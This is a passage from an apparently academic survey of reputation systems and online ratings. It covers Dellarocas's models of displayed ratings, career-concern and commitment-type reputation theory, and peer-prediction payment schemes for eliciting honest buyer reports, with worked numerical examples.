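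The formula does not include N, the number of ratings displayed, so a marketplace that displays only the latest rating can do as well as one that displays the latest thirty. Dellarocas proves that even publishing every rating ever given would not raise the seller's best attainable profit. Suppose clients would pay the gutter cleaner 2 for a proper cleaning and nothing else changes. To keep him honest, a bad rating must still cost him 1.05 in later profits. If clients see only his latest rating, the price after a bad one has to drop from 2 to 0.95. If they see ten, each bad rating lowers the price by only 0.15, but it stays visible for ten jobs on average. He loses 1.05 either way, unfair ratings arrive equally often, and his profit averages 1.45 instead of 1.60 in both cases. By contrast, buyers who want to learn a fixed quality learn far more from ten ratings than from one.

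A record can be too long for this scheme to work, because every additional bad rating on display has to lower the price further, and the price cannot fall below zero. At a price of 2, the scheme works for records of up to 19 ratings. At a price of 1, it does not work even for a single rating, because the seller would have to lose more than the price of the next job. The marketplace would then need bans, which spread the loss over a seller's career.

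The price falls after a bad rating because clients expect worse service, and they are right only if the cleaner provides worse service. In the version with one rating on display, he cleans properly every time after a good rating but only 47% of the time after a bad one. Real sellers probably don't mix their conduct in such exact proportions, but the general pattern could appear in data. A seller whose quality never changes is no more likely to get a bad rating just after his first one than just before it, whereas a disciplined seller may be. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's model, too, sellers make less effort after their first negative rating, and further negatives arrive faster.

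Dellarocas applied the theory to eBay, assuming that 1% of honest sales go wrong and 1% of dishonest ones turn out well. Ratings can then support honest trade even if buyers value the item at only about 4% more than it costs the seller to deliver. Once they value it at twice that cost, honest sellers get 99% of the ideal profit. Even if half of all buyers leave no rating, about 1% of ratings should be negative. Resnick and Zeckhauser had found that fewer than 1% of the ratings buyers left on eBay were negative or neutral, and thought that buyers might be afraid of retaliation. Dellarocas argued that the low number of complaints could instead show that the system worked.

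This support is weaker than it looks. In his calculation nearly everyone is honest, so the share of negative ratings is close to the 1% of honest sales he assumed would go wrong. The same share would appear if most eBay sellers were honest by nature and ratings disciplined nobody.

### Silence, mistakes and new names

Many buyers never leave a rating. Dellarocas compares three ways to treat their silence: count it as a good rating, count it as a bad one, or ignore it, as eBay did at the time. The seller's highest attainable profit when silence counts as good is never lower than under the other two rules. Ignoring silence gives the same profit only if satisfied and dissatisfied buyers are equally likely to rate.

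The gutter cleaner example shows the size of the effect. The last column of this table applies the formula above to a price of 1, at which he can make at most 0.60 per period.

| Case | Chance of a bad rating with effort | Chance without effort | Profit lost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every client rates correctly | 15% | 55% | 0.15 |
| 5% of clients press the wrong button | 18.5% | 54.5% | 0.21 |
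| Half of clients are silent, and silence counts as good | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.15 |
| Half of clients are silent, and silence counts as bad | 57.5% | 77.5% | 1.15 |

In the third case, each punishment must be twice as heavy to deter him, but unfair bad ratings are half as common, so the loss is unchanged. He does need a larger margin, because a heavier punishment requires him to have more to lose. In the last case, the loss exceeds everything he could earn, so no rule would make him clean. Counting silence as good would be a poor way to find out which sellers are better, because it mixes real praise with missing ratings.

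Name changes are a greater danger. If the cleaner can return under a new name with a clean record, he can escape any bad rating without penalty, so he will skip every job and nobody will hire him. Dellarocas's remedy is to start every newcomer with the worst possible record, so that a new name is never better than an old one. A newcomer then has to accept low prices at first while he improves his record.

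Here a short record has a clear advantage. At a price of 2, a cleaner with a spotless record expects future profits worth 29. If the marketplace displays only the latest rating, starting with a bad one costs a newcomer 1.05. If it displays ten, he starts with ten bad ones, which costs him 10.5, more than a third of those profits. Dellarocas proves that when new names are free, no scheme based on publishing ratings does better than displaying a single rating and starting newcomers with a bad one. Newcomers in Cabral's model earn less because buyers suspect them of being failed sellers using new names, but Dellarocas's newcomers earn less even though everyone knows they are as good as any established seller.

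Dellarocas also finds that the results hold approximately when many sellers compete, provided that there are many buyers. But they depend on what buyers get from a seller who makes no effort. In the 2005 article, low effort is worthless to buyers, as in the gutter example. In the working paper, only a bad outcome is worthless, so a lazy seller who gets lucky still provides value. If clients valued dry gutters however they came about, they would pay a lazy cleaner 0.53, more than the 0.45 that an honest one keeps under threat, so disciplining the cleaner would cost more than it gained.

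### Working hard to look talented

Bar-Isaac and Tadelis observe that adding hidden types to a hidden-effort problem can ease or worsen it. It can help, for example, by giving a seller a reason to work that doesn't depend on punishment, because he wants buyers to think he is capable.

Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) studies this motive among managers. Eugene Fama had argued that managers need no special contracts to make them work, since their future pay depends on their current performance. In Holmström's model, a manager's output in each period is the sum of his talent, his effort and a random error. At first nobody knows his talent, including the manager. Employers pay him in advance what they expect him to produce, so he has no immediate reward for working. But if he works harder than they expect, output rises, they attribute the rise to talent, and they pay him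 more in every later period.

Employers in the model know how much effort a manager in his position will make, and they subtract it before judging his talent. Holmström compares this to a rat race, because the manager must still make the effort or employers will think he is less talented.

The manager's motive to work hard fades as employers learn about his talent. Suppose the variance of their initial beliefs about it equals the variance of the random noise in one period's output. An extra unit of output in the first period then raises his pay by 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, 1/4 in the fourth and so on. With a discount factor of 0.95, these gains are worth 2.15 in total. An extra unit in the tenth period brings gains worth 0.86, and one in the fiftieth only 0.29. Since the unit itself is worth 1, he works too hard early in his career and too little later, and his effort eventually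 shrinks towards zero. Heinsalu (2018) corrected some of the mathematics in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* and found that the results remained qualitatively the same.

Informing buyers can therefore weaken the discipline on a seller with a public record. The faster ratings reveal how good he is, the sooner he loses his incentive to impress buyers. A cleaner whom clients judge only by his skill would be most careful as a newcomer and least careful once he had a thousand ratings.

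In Holmström's model, the manager's motive to work lasts if his talent changes over time. If the random change in talent between periods has a tenth of the variance of the error in output, an extra unit of output is worth 0.84 to him however long he has worked. If he does not discount the future, it is worth exactly 1 and he makes the ideal effort, so Fama was right in this special case. Changes in talent make old ratings less useful to buyers, but they give the seller a lasting reason to work.

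### The chance that a seller is honest by nature

A commitment type is a seller who always makes the effort, whatever his incentives. If buyers think there is a small chance that a seller is this type, an ordinary seller can profit by behaving like one.

In the game that Li and Pei (2021) describe, a customer buys a firm's high-end product only if she thinks the firm is likely enough to make an effort. In a single sale, the firm would always do better to slack. Suppose she needs the probability to be at least 50% and otherwise buys a cheaper product, and everyone can see afterwards whether the firm made the effort. Customers start with a 1% belief that the firm is a commitment type, which always makes the effort. If a customer buys the cheaper product, she must have thought effort less than 50% likely, so when the firm makes the effort anyway, Bayes' rule more than doubles the belief that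 it is a commitment type. After six such sales that belief exceeds 64%, and customers will buy the high-end product as long as the firm keeps making the effort. A firm that never slacks can therefore lose at most six high-end sales to distrust. With a discount factor of 0.99, even six lost sales at the start would cost it only about 6% of the value of selling the high-end product forever.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved the general version. In every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient player who faces a series of one-time opponents gets nearly the payoff he would get by publicly committing to his best course of action, however small the initial chance that he is a commitment type. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024), a set of lecture slides, contrasts this sharp prediction with the many outcomes that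 repeated games allow when everyone knows the players' types. In one of those outcomes, buyers never trust the seller. When a commitment type is possible, that distrust cannot last against a patient seller who keeps delivering high quality.

The proof works only if the record keeps growing while buyers are still suspicious. If they left, the seller would have no chance to surprise them. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games that can end early in this way, where patience alone may not secure the full payoff, and identifies the conditions under which the long-lived player still gets it.

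*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) extended the result to the case where ratings show effort only imperfectly. A patient enough gutter cleaner could then make close to 0.60 per period instead of 0.45. A small doubt about his type nearly eliminates the loss from unfair bad ratings, because a cleaner who always does the job has the same record as a commitment type. About 15% of his ratings are bad, and buyers come to see that as normal for an honest cleaner.

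But this benefit is temporary. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that when outcomes are noisy, buyers almost surely find out eventually that an ordinary seller is ordinary. Suppose clients are 99% sure that the cleaner is a commitment type and think an ordinary cleaner would skip the job, so they pay 0.99. They will pay 0.99 again if his next rating is good and 0.96 if it is bad. Skipping one cleaning saves him 0.4 and makes it somewhat more likely that his next price will be 0.03 lower. The better his reputation, the less one lapse can hurt it, so he skips the cleaning. Over many jobs, though, clients notice that he gets more bad ratings than a commitment type would.

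He cannot avoid this by resolving never to lapse. If clients were certain that an ordinary cleaner would always do the job, they would expect the same work from him as from a commitment type, so they would learn nothing from his ratings. A bad rating would then not lower his price, and he would have no reason to do the job.

Cripps and colleagues explain that the two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Fudenberg and Levine fix the initial chance of a commitment type and show that as the seller becomes more patient, his average profit, calculated at the start, approaches the ideal. Cripps and colleagues also fix the seller's patience and ask what happens eventually. A very patient seller may behave well for a long time before his reputation wears away, so his early customers get better service than later ones, even though the later ones see a much longer record.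 Reputations can last forever if buyers observe effort perfectly, because a single lapse would then expose the seller at once.

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing buyers' uncertainty about the seller's type, much as changing talent does in Holmström's model. In real markets, this can happen when a business changes hands or hires a new manager without telling its customers.

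### Quality chosen once

Some sellers choose their quality only when they enter the market. A restaurateur decides how much to spend on his kitchen before he opens, and an app developer decides how carefully to build the app before releasing it. Their quality is fixed after that, so each rating informs buyers about it. But the prospect of ratings also influences the quality they choose.

Atkeson, Hellwig and Ordonez (2012) model such a market in *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns*. A firm can make a costly investment that buyers cannot see and enter with a high-quality product, or enter at no cost with a product that does more harm than good. If buyers never learn anything about quality, no firm invests and the market shuts down. If they see noisy public signals about each firm, some entrants invest. They cannot all invest, because buyers would then trust every newcomer,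 and low-quality firms could enter and make money until the signals exposed them.

Atkeson and colleagues show that the government can improve the market by charging every entrant a fee, even if it knows nothing about any firm's quality. Low-quality firms will enter only if initial prices are high enough for them to earn back the fee before buyers discover their quality. Buyers will pay those prices only if a larger share of newcomers is good, so in equilibrium the fee raises the average quality of entrants. Adding a production subsidy to make up for the firms the fee discourages can bring the market arbitrarily close to the ideal.

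When a fee is the only tool, the best fee depends on how buyers learn. If they learn mainly from occasional failures that expose bad firms, a higher fee always improves quality, increases entry and makes society better off. If they learn mainly from occasional successes that only good firms achieve, any fee reduces entry, but a small one is still worth charging. Vellodi recommends making entry more attractive, which is nearly the opposite advice, using a model in which firms cannot choose their quality.

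## Theory: paying buyers to report honestly

Ratings can inform buyers or discipline sellers only if enough buyers leave them and most of those buyers tell the truth. The models above assume both, although an ordinary buyer has little reason to do either.

### Why buyers stay silent or lie

Witkowski points out that a buyer may have to open an account, log in and fill out a form to rate a seller, and that only other people benefit from her rating. Economic theory therefore predicts too few ratings. Yet Miller and colleagues cite a large sample of eBay trades from 1999 in which more than half of all transactions received feedback. The buyers who volunteer ratings are not typical, however. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, cite research in which most Amazon ratings of books and CDs were either very good or very bad. In controlled experiments, opinions of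 the same items clustered in the middle, so people with moderate opinions were probably not posting ratings.

Some buyers lie, perhaps to be nice or because they fear the seller will retaliate. On eBay before 2008, sellers often waited for the buyer's rating and answered a bad one with a bad one of their own. Sellers also pay for praise and disparage their competitors, and some authors have reviewed their own books on Amazon. Even a buyer with no connection to the seller can gain by lying. Jurca gives the example of Alice, who has found a good plumber. If she calls him bad, he will stay cheap and available. If he had been bad, she could still praise him to make other plumbers look worse by comparison, and so easier for her to hire.

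A flat fee for each rating would bring in more ratings, but buyers who lie would collect it too. The marketplace can't check ratings directly because it never uses the goods. It can only compare one buyer's rating with other buyers' ratings.

### Treating a rating as a forecast

Paying buyers when their ratings agree can reward dishonest reports. In the running example, H and L sellers are equally common and satisfy 85% and 45% of their buyers. A disappointed buyer thinks that her seller is probably L, but she still expects the next buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.54. If the marketplace paid for agreement, she would do better to report "good".

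Miller and colleagues solved this problem with a method they call peer prediction. The marketplace picks another buyer of the same seller, the reference rater. It then uses the first buyer's rating to forecast what the reference rater will report, and pays the first buyer according to how good the forecast turns out to be. A rating of "good" produces a forecast that the reference rater will be satisfied with probability 0.71, and a rating of "bad" produces a forecast of 0.54. (The 2004 draft misprints 0.71 as 0.51 in one place.)

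The payment formula has to reward accurate forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster expects the highest score by stating her true belief. One such formula, the logarithmic rule, pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened:

| Buyer's rating | Forecast that the reference rater is satisfied | Score if the reference rater reports "good" | Score if the reference rater reports "bad" |
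|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.71 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Bad | 0.54 | −0.62 | −0.77 |

A disappointed buyer expects a "good" report from the reference rater with probability 0.54. Her expected score is −0.69 if she honestly reports "bad" and −0.76 if she lies (the paper gives −0.75 because it rounds the probabilities first). A satisfied buyer expects −0.60 from honesty and −0.67 from a lie. Rating "good" amounts to a more confident forecast than rating "bad". It loses little if the reference rater reports "good" and a lot if she reports "bad", so only a buyer with reason to be optimistic should make it.

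To see why the rule works in general, suppose that a buyer believes the reference rater will report "good" with probability p, and the marketplace's forecast is q. Her expected score is

p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

This rises with q when q is below p and falls when q is above p, so she wants the forecast to equal her own belief. The marketplace calculates its forecasts by Bayes' rule from the same prior she holds, so the forecast will equal p if she reports her experience truthfully and differ from p if she lies.

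The proof that honesty is an equilibrium rests on two more conditions. First, a buyer's experience must change her forecast of the reference rater's experience, which is called stochastic relevance. Miller and colleagues prove that when types differ in how often they satisfy buyers, this condition fails only by numerical coincidence. Second, the reference rater must report honestly, so that a forecast of her experience is also a forecast of her report. A buyer then does worse by lying when everyone else is honest, so honesty is a strict Nash equilibrium. Buyers don't have to do the arithmetic, but they must trust the marketplace to do it correctly. Miller and colleagues suggest that outside experts or auditors could vouch for the calculations.

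The marketplace can award scores as money, discounts, privileges or points that raters care about. Honest reporting still earns the highest expected score if the marketplace multiplies every score by the same positive number or adds the same constant to each, so it can avoid negative payments and make the stakes as large as it likes. Suppose that thinking back over a purchase takes effort that a buyer values at 10 cents. Without that effort, her best rating is "good", with an expected score of −0.656. If she makes the effort and reports honestly, her expected score is −0.632. The difference of 0.024 covers her effort only if each point is worth at least about $4.15. After adding a constant to make the lowest payment zero, the marketplace would pay about $2.50 per rating to elicit 10 cents' worth of effort.

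With at least three raters, the marketplace can instead balance its books by charging each rater the score of another rater whose score her own rating cannot affect. The average rater then gains nothing, so the marketplace needs another way to persuade people to take part.

Buyers usually arrive one at a time, so each buyer's natural reference rater is the next one. But then the last buyer has no reference rater and no reason to be honest. The buyer before her therefore cannot count on an honest comparison, and the problem spreads back to the first buyer. Miller and colleagues propose holding back the last three ratings until all three are in, then scoring them against one another in a ring.

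### The cheapest payments that work

Proper scoring rules are easy to write down but expensive. A marketplace can pay less by choosing each payment separately. Let it pay a when a buyer and her reference rater both report "good", b when both report "bad", and nothing when they differ. Let P be the chance that the reference rater is satisfied if the buyer was satisfied, and Q the chance if the buyer was disappointed. If a buyer could gain up to m by lying, honesty requires

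P × a − (1 − P) × b ≥ m (for a satisfied buyer)

(1 − Q) × b − Q × a ≥ m (for a disappointed buyer)

Adding the two conditions gives

a + b ≥ 2m / (P − Q)

The payments therefore depend on P − Q, the gap between the two forecasts, which is 0.176 in the running example. If a buyer can gain up to $1 by lying, the cheapest payments that deter it are $4.28 for matching a "good" rating and $7.09 for matching a "bad" one, and an honest buyer gets $3.13 on average. The payment for matching "bad" ratings must be higher because those matches are rarer, which is also why equal payments for agreement fail here. The logarithmic rule, scaled up to deter the same lies, would cost $9.45 on average.

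Jurca finds such payments by linear programming, a standard method of minimizing a total subject to conditions like these. A five-level rating scale needs 25 payments, one for each combination of a rating and a reference rating. In his plumber example, a good plumber satisfies 90% of his clients and a bad one 15%, and Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that hers is good. She could gain 6% of the plumber's price by falsely calling him bad and 2% by falsely calling him good, and filing a report costs her 1%. The cheapest payments average 6.6% of the price, compared with 17% to 22% for the standard scoring rules. Across randomly generated examples, the cheapest payments cost about half as much as the standard rules.

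Marketplaces rarely know how much a buyer could gain by lying. Jurca's method can also start from a budget and find the payments that deter buyers with the most to gain from lying. With the same 6.6% as its budget, the marketplace could deter any lie that would gain the buyer up to 4.7% of the price.

The payments must also change as ratings accumulate, because every rating changes what the next buyer expects. In the running example, a + b must be at least $11.38 for a seller with no ratings, $26 for a seller with eight good ratings and two bad ones, and more than $33,000 for a seller with 32 good and 8 bad. By then buyers are practically certain that the seller is H. A satisfied buyer and a disappointed one expect almost the same rating from the next buyer, so only very large payments can make honest reporting worthwhile. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because a further rating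 would teach buyers almost nothing and a lie would barely mislead them. If quality drifts, buyers always have some doubt about the seller, so there is still a reason to pay for honest ratings.

### When everyone gives the same rating

Honesty is an equilibrium, but not the only one. If every buyer reported "good" whatever her experience, all the ratings would match, and any buyer who reported "bad" would lose money. The same would be true if everyone reported "bad". With the payments of $4.28 and $7.09, buyers who always said "bad" would get $7.09 each, instead of the average of $3.13 they would get by reporting honestly.

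Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that every scheme of this kind with two possible ratings and one reference rater has a lying equilibrium that pays buyers more than honesty does. For honesty to pay, "good" must earn more than "bad" when the reference rating is good, and less when it is bad. The highest of the four possible payments must therefore go to a buyer whose rating matches the reference rating. If all buyers always give that rating, they get the highest payment every time, while honest buyers get it only some of the time.

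Jurca and Faltings's answer relies on the fact that even an excellent product sometimes disappoints, so unanimous praise is suspicious. They compare each rating with at least four others and pay most when all but one of them match it. A simple version for the running example collects ratings in batches of five. A buyer who reports "good" gets $1 if exactly three of the other four ratings are good, and a buyer who reports "bad" gets $1.50 if exactly one is. If everyone else is honest, a satisfied buyer expects to earn 31 cents by reporting honestly and 17 cents by lying, while a disappointed buyer expects 36 cents and 24 cents. If all five buyers give the same rating, they get nothing.

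A better organized group could still cheat this version. If four buyers agreed to say "good" and one to say "bad", the four would get $1 each, three times what an honest buyer expects. Jurca and Faltings therefore classify groups by size, by whether members can follow different reporting strategies, and by whether they can pay one another. They search by computer for payments that resist each kind of group. No payments can work if one person controls every account.

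Miller and colleagues had thought collusion less of a threat. If raters fund one another's payments, they cannot all get richer by colluding, and if the marketplace chooses reference raters at random after the ratings are in, a smaller group will find it hard to coordinate. But when raters fund all the payments, the marketplace has no way to compensate them for their effort.

### Buyers with different expectations

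These schemes require the marketplace to know the prior (the chance that a seller is good and how often each type of seller satisfies buyers) and buyers to agree with it. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes consider this requirement the most important obstacle to using peer prediction in practice. They knew of no practical use of peer prediction at the time.

Miller and colleagues suggested that a marketplace could estimate the prior from old ratings. Witkowski and Parkes object that this is circular. If buyers gave those ratings honestly without payment, there was no problem to solve, and if they did not, the marketplace will learn the wrong prior. But a marketplace might have mostly honest ratings now and fear more lies later, and Jurca's thesis shows how to design payments that tolerate small errors in the prior. However, a marketplace cannot easily tell how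 large its errors are.

Asking a buyer, after her purchase, how likely the next buyer is to be satisfied would not reveal her own experience. Suppose a camera satisfies 80% of buyers if the model is good and 10% if it is bad. A buyer who thinks the model has a 70% chance of being good initially puts the next buyer's chance of satisfaction at 59%. If her own camera disappoints her, she lowers that estimate to 34%. But a buyer whose estimate started at 14% and who was then satisfied would also answer 34%.

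Witkowski and Parkes therefore ask for the buyer's estimate twice, once when she orders the camera and again after she has used it. If her estimate has risen, the marketplace infers that she was satisfied, and if it has fallen, that she was disappointed. It scores both estimates against another buyer's experience, which it infers in the same way. The method works whatever buyers expect at the start, and nobody needs to know anyone else's expectations. The buyer has to give her first estimate before using the camera, because afterward she could make one up.

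Most shoppers would not want to state two probabilities per purchase. In a second version, the buyer gives an estimate before she uses the camera and afterwards says only "good" or "bad". The marketplace moves her estimate up or down by a fixed step and scores the result. It needs to know only the smallest amount by which a good or bad experience shifts any buyer's expectations. Both versions work only for ratings with two levels.

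### Comparing ratings of several sellers

A marketplace has another way to detect uninformative agreement when buyers rate more than one seller. Dasgupta and Ghosh's *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* proposes a payment for such raters, for uses such as peer grading. Two people who rate the same item get a point if they agree, and the operator subtracts the agreement expected from their ratings of other, unrelated items.

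In the running example, two honest buyers agree about the same seller 62.5% of the time. Their ratings of two different sellers agree 54.5% of the time, because most experiences are good. Honest buyers earn the difference, 0.08 points on average. Buyers who always say "good" always agree, whether they rate the same seller or different ones, so they earn nothing, as do buyers who toss coins. If everyone else is honest, a disappointed buyer expects to gain 0.114 points by saying so and to lose 0.114 by lying. The marketplace does not need to know how many sellers are H or how often they satisfy buyers.

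Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for raters to make an effort and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays them more. Always saying "good" is also an equilibrium, but it pays them less. If there is even a small chance that each item has one rater who is certain to be honest, the honest equilibrium is essentially the only one.

The earlier scheme requires each person to rate at least two items on a two-level scale. The scheme in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2018) allows more levels and lets each person rate as few as one item. It pays raters for agreeing, but pays less for answers on which pairs of raters often agree, so a matching complaint earns more than matching praise where complaints are rare. The operator estimates how often raters agree on each answer from all the items together, which requires many items. When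 the number of items is large, honesty is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays much more.

Both designs suit a large marketplace with thousands of similar sellers better than a website with a few very different ones, because they need other sellers' ratings to estimate how much agreement to expect about any one seller.

### Experiences finer than the scale

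In all these models, each buyer has a good or bad experience and reports one or the other. In reality, a meal can be anything from inedible to superb, and a diner has to decide where "good" begins. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this changes the results.

Suppose a restaurant website pays diners when their reports agree and asks them to call a meal good only if it was slightly better than average. Each diner's impression is the sum of the restaurant's quality and her own random error, both normally distributed. A diner whose meal only just met the standard should conclude that she was probably a little lucky and that most other diners' meals fell short of it, so she does better to report "bad". As diners like her change their reports, the effective standard rises and the diners just above it face the same choice, until everyone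 reports "bad" about everything. If the website sets the standard slightly below average, everyone ends up reporting "good". Only a standard of exactly average is an equilibrium, and any small disturbance upsets it.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment does better because in many cases it has a stable standard, one to which diners return after a disturbance, and its uninformative equilibria are unstable. But there is often only one stable standard, and it depends on how diners' experiences vary, so the website cannot choose what "good" means. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for a finer report, such as low, medium or high, which the website then translates into "good" or "bad". This gives the website a wider choice of stable standards.

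In earlier work on a version of this problem, Miller and colleagues proved that a marketplace can find boundaries and payments that elicit honest ratings on a scale with any number of levels, provided there are two types of product and a better experience is always stronger evidence of the good type. Their method divides buyers' beliefs about the product, rather than their experiences, into equal intervals, though they note that other divisions may also work. They left open whether such honest ratings are possible with more than two types.

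A marketplace that only wants to rank sellers could accept a rating standard it did not choose, as long as the same standard applied to every seller, but buyers who want to know what four stars means would be worse off.

### Why the payments need common quality

Every scheme so far works because a buyer's experience changes what she expects of another buyer's, and it does so because both experiences depend on the same unknown quality. If a seller satisfies a fixed share of his buyers, and buyers know how that share varies among sellers but not which seller they have met, the gap between the two forecasts is

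P − Q = (variance of the share among sellers) / (chance of a good experience × chance of a bad one)

In the running example the shares are 0.85 and 0.45, and their variance is 0.04. Dividing this by 0.65 × 0.35 gives 0.176.

Under pure moral hazard, all sellers are alike and follow the same strategy, so the variance is zero. If a gutter cleaner skips one job in five at random, a client whose gutters overflow learns that she was unlucky or that he skipped her job, but nothing about the next client's job, so P equals Q. Adding the two honesty conditions then gives 0 ≥ 2m, which is impossible if she has anything to gain by lying. The same argument covers every payment that depends on her report and another buyer's, if a is what she gains by saying "good" instead of "bad" when the other report is good, and b is what she gains by saying "bad" instead of "good" when the other report is bad.

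The later designs fail for the same reason. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, two clients of the cleaner would agree about him no more often than chance predicts, so they would earn nothing on average for their reports. Under Witkowski and Parkes's design, buyers would give the same estimate before and after the cleaning, so the marketplace could infer nothing from their estimates.

Miller and colleagues thought that their method could extend to websites where people rate sellers instead of products, such as eBay, but they warned in a footnote that a seller who varied his service strategically might break the link between one rater's experience and the next. Paying for honest reports is therefore easier when the reports inform buyers about fixed quality than when a marketplace needs them to discipline sellers.

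### Payments when a seller might be honest by nature

Witkowski asks what would restore the link in a market such as eBay. He starts with a marketplace whose threats would make an ordinary seller cooperate some of the time if buyers reported honestly. He then adds a chance that the seller is a commitment type, who always cooperates. Buyers rate in pairs, and the seller decides how to treat both before seeing either report. Witkowski proves that payments can make honest reporting an equilibrium if and only if the chance of a commitment type is strictly between zero and one.

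The proof first shows that suitable payments exist exactly when P and Q differ. If they are equal, the honesty conditions contradict each other. If P is greater than Q, the marketplace can choose any number g between them and set a = 1 − g and b = g. A satisfied buyer then gains P − g by being honest, and a disappointed buyer gains g − Q. Both gains are positive, so the marketplace can scale up the payments until the gains outweigh any benefit from lying.

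P and Q differ when buyers are uncertain about the seller's type. If buyers are certain that he is ordinary, or certain that he is a commitment type, one buyer's experience cannot change what she expects another buyer to experience. If they are uncertain, a good experience makes the commitment type more likely, because an ordinary seller sometimes cheats and so satisfies fewer buyers. Another good experience then becomes more likely too, so P is greater than Q.

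The result shows that suitable payments exist, but not that a marketplace could afford them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the seller is a commitment type, who always cooperates, and that an ordinary seller cooperates 80% of the time. A buyer has a 90% chance of being satisfied if the seller cooperates and a 20% chance if he doesn't. A commitment type then satisfies 90% of his buyers and an ordinary seller 76%. A good experience raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that the seller is a commitment type from 10% to 11.6%, and a bad one lowers it to 4.4%. She therefore expects the next buyer to be satisfied with probability 77.6% after a good experience and 76.6% after a bad one.

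The gap is 0.010, compared with 0.176 in the running example, so a + b must be about 17 times larger. To deter a lie worth $1, the marketplace would have to pay $45 for matching good ratings and $153 for matching bad ones. An honest buyer would get $35 on average instead of $3.13. This might be tolerable if lies were worth only a few cents, but not if a seller were offering $5 for a good review.

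The payments must be even larger when the threat to sellers works better. If the ordinary seller cooperated 95% of the time instead of 80%, he would be hard to distinguish from a commitment type, the gap would shrink to about 0.001, and a + b would have to exceed $2,000. The payments also grow with time, since buyers eventually learn from a noisy record that an ordinary seller is ordinary. Witkowski notes that buyers' doubt never disappears completely, so suitable payments always exist, but they can become arbitrarily large.

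Real marketplaces could probably use smaller payments than this example, because their sellers differ more. If half of all sellers were honest by nature and nothing else changed, a + b would fall from $198 to $58. The payments shrink as adverse selection increases.

### Customers who come back

A regular customer can also influence a business by threatening to go elsewhere. Jurca and Faltings used this threat to design CONFESS, a mechanism for businesses such as barbers, couriers and hotels. It does not require one client's experience to be related to another's.

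In CONFESS, the provider reports first. After doing the work, he can admit that it went wrong and refund the client, and the mechanism then records a neutral report that does him no harm. The mechanism asks the client for a report only if the provider claims that the service was good. If she says that it was bad, one of them must be lying, so the provider gets a damaging bad rating and the client pays a small fine.

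Jurca and Faltings illustrate this with a pizza that must arrive within 30 minutes. A hot pizza is worth 2 to the client and a cold one is worth nothing. Home delivery costs her 1, and going to a restaurant where the pizza is always hot costs her 1.2. Sending a courier at once costs the pizza service 0.8, and 1% of pizzas still arrive late.

In the best equilibrium, the service always sends a courier at once and refunds the client whenever the pizza is late. If it ever charged her for a cold pizza, she would switch to the restaurant for good. The service would gain 1 by keeping her money but lose an average profit of 0.19 on each later order, so it stays honest if she orders often enough. With a daily discount factor of 0.996, that means at least once every six weeks.

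There are also worse equilibria. The fine discourages complaints, and the pizza service might refuse to serve clients who complain. It can therefore deliver a few pizzas late on purpose, and the client will report good service as long as she still prefers home delivery to the restaurant. Jurca and Faltings prove that clients never file a negative report in any equilibrium where neither side can be made better off without hurting the other, so the only false reports there are those that praise bad service.

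The client's alternative limits how many false reports there can be. The restaurant gives her 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. If a share γ of home deliveries is late and she pays for them anyway, home delivery gives her 2 × (1 − γ) − 1. She will keep ordering only if this is at least 0.8, which means that γ is at most 10% and at least 90% of the recorded reports are true. If a restaurant opened that charged only 1.05, the limit on γ would fall to 2.5%. Competition therefore makes the ratings more accurate, because a client with a better alternative will tolerate fewer late deliveries.

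The limit can be even tighter if clients have reputations of their own. Suppose the pizza service thinks some clients always report the truth, whatever the fine. An ordinary client can imitate them by complaining about every late pizza. Each complaint gives the service a bad rating, and eventually it decides that cheating her is not worth the risk. In Jurca and Faltings's example, a bad rating costs the service 2.5 and the client expects to order about 20 times. If the service believes that 20% of clients always tell the truth, it will cheat such a client at most three times. If it believes that 40% do, it will cheat her at most once, and false reports nearly disappear.

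The small fine would not stop a client who wanted to harm the service from complaining about pizzas that arrived hot. If honest clients never complain falsely, one false complaint identifies a malicious client, and the service can then make no effort on her orders and simply refund them. She gains nothing more by ordering, and the mechanism records no further complaints. If honest clients sometimes press the wrong button, the service has to tolerate some false complaints. With a profit of 0.19 per order and a loss of 2.5 per bad rating, it can afford them on up to 7.6% of a client's orders. A malicious client could stay below that rate to avoid being identified, so Jurca and Faltings recommend making rating forms hard to fill out wrongly. They also assume that clients cannot easily change their names.

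CONFESS works only if the provider finds out when his service has failed, as a courier does when a parcel goes missing, and the client expects to return. Most eBay buyers never deal with the same seller again, so they have no future orders to withhold.

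## Laboratory and field experiments

In a laboratory market, researchers set the payoffs and see every decision. They can let sellers choose how to treat each buyer or use computerized sellers that always deliver the same quality, and they can show ratings to one group of buyers and hide them from another. They can't control participants' character, though, and some students will keep a promise even when it costs them money.

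In a real marketplace, researchers can't make a seller more skilled or more honest, but they can change what buyers know about him, for example by selling similar goods under two names or by rating a worker whom nobody has rated before. Laboratory markets are therefore better for testing whether ratings change sellers' behavior, and field experiments for testing whether they change buyers' behavior.

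### Selling with and without a record

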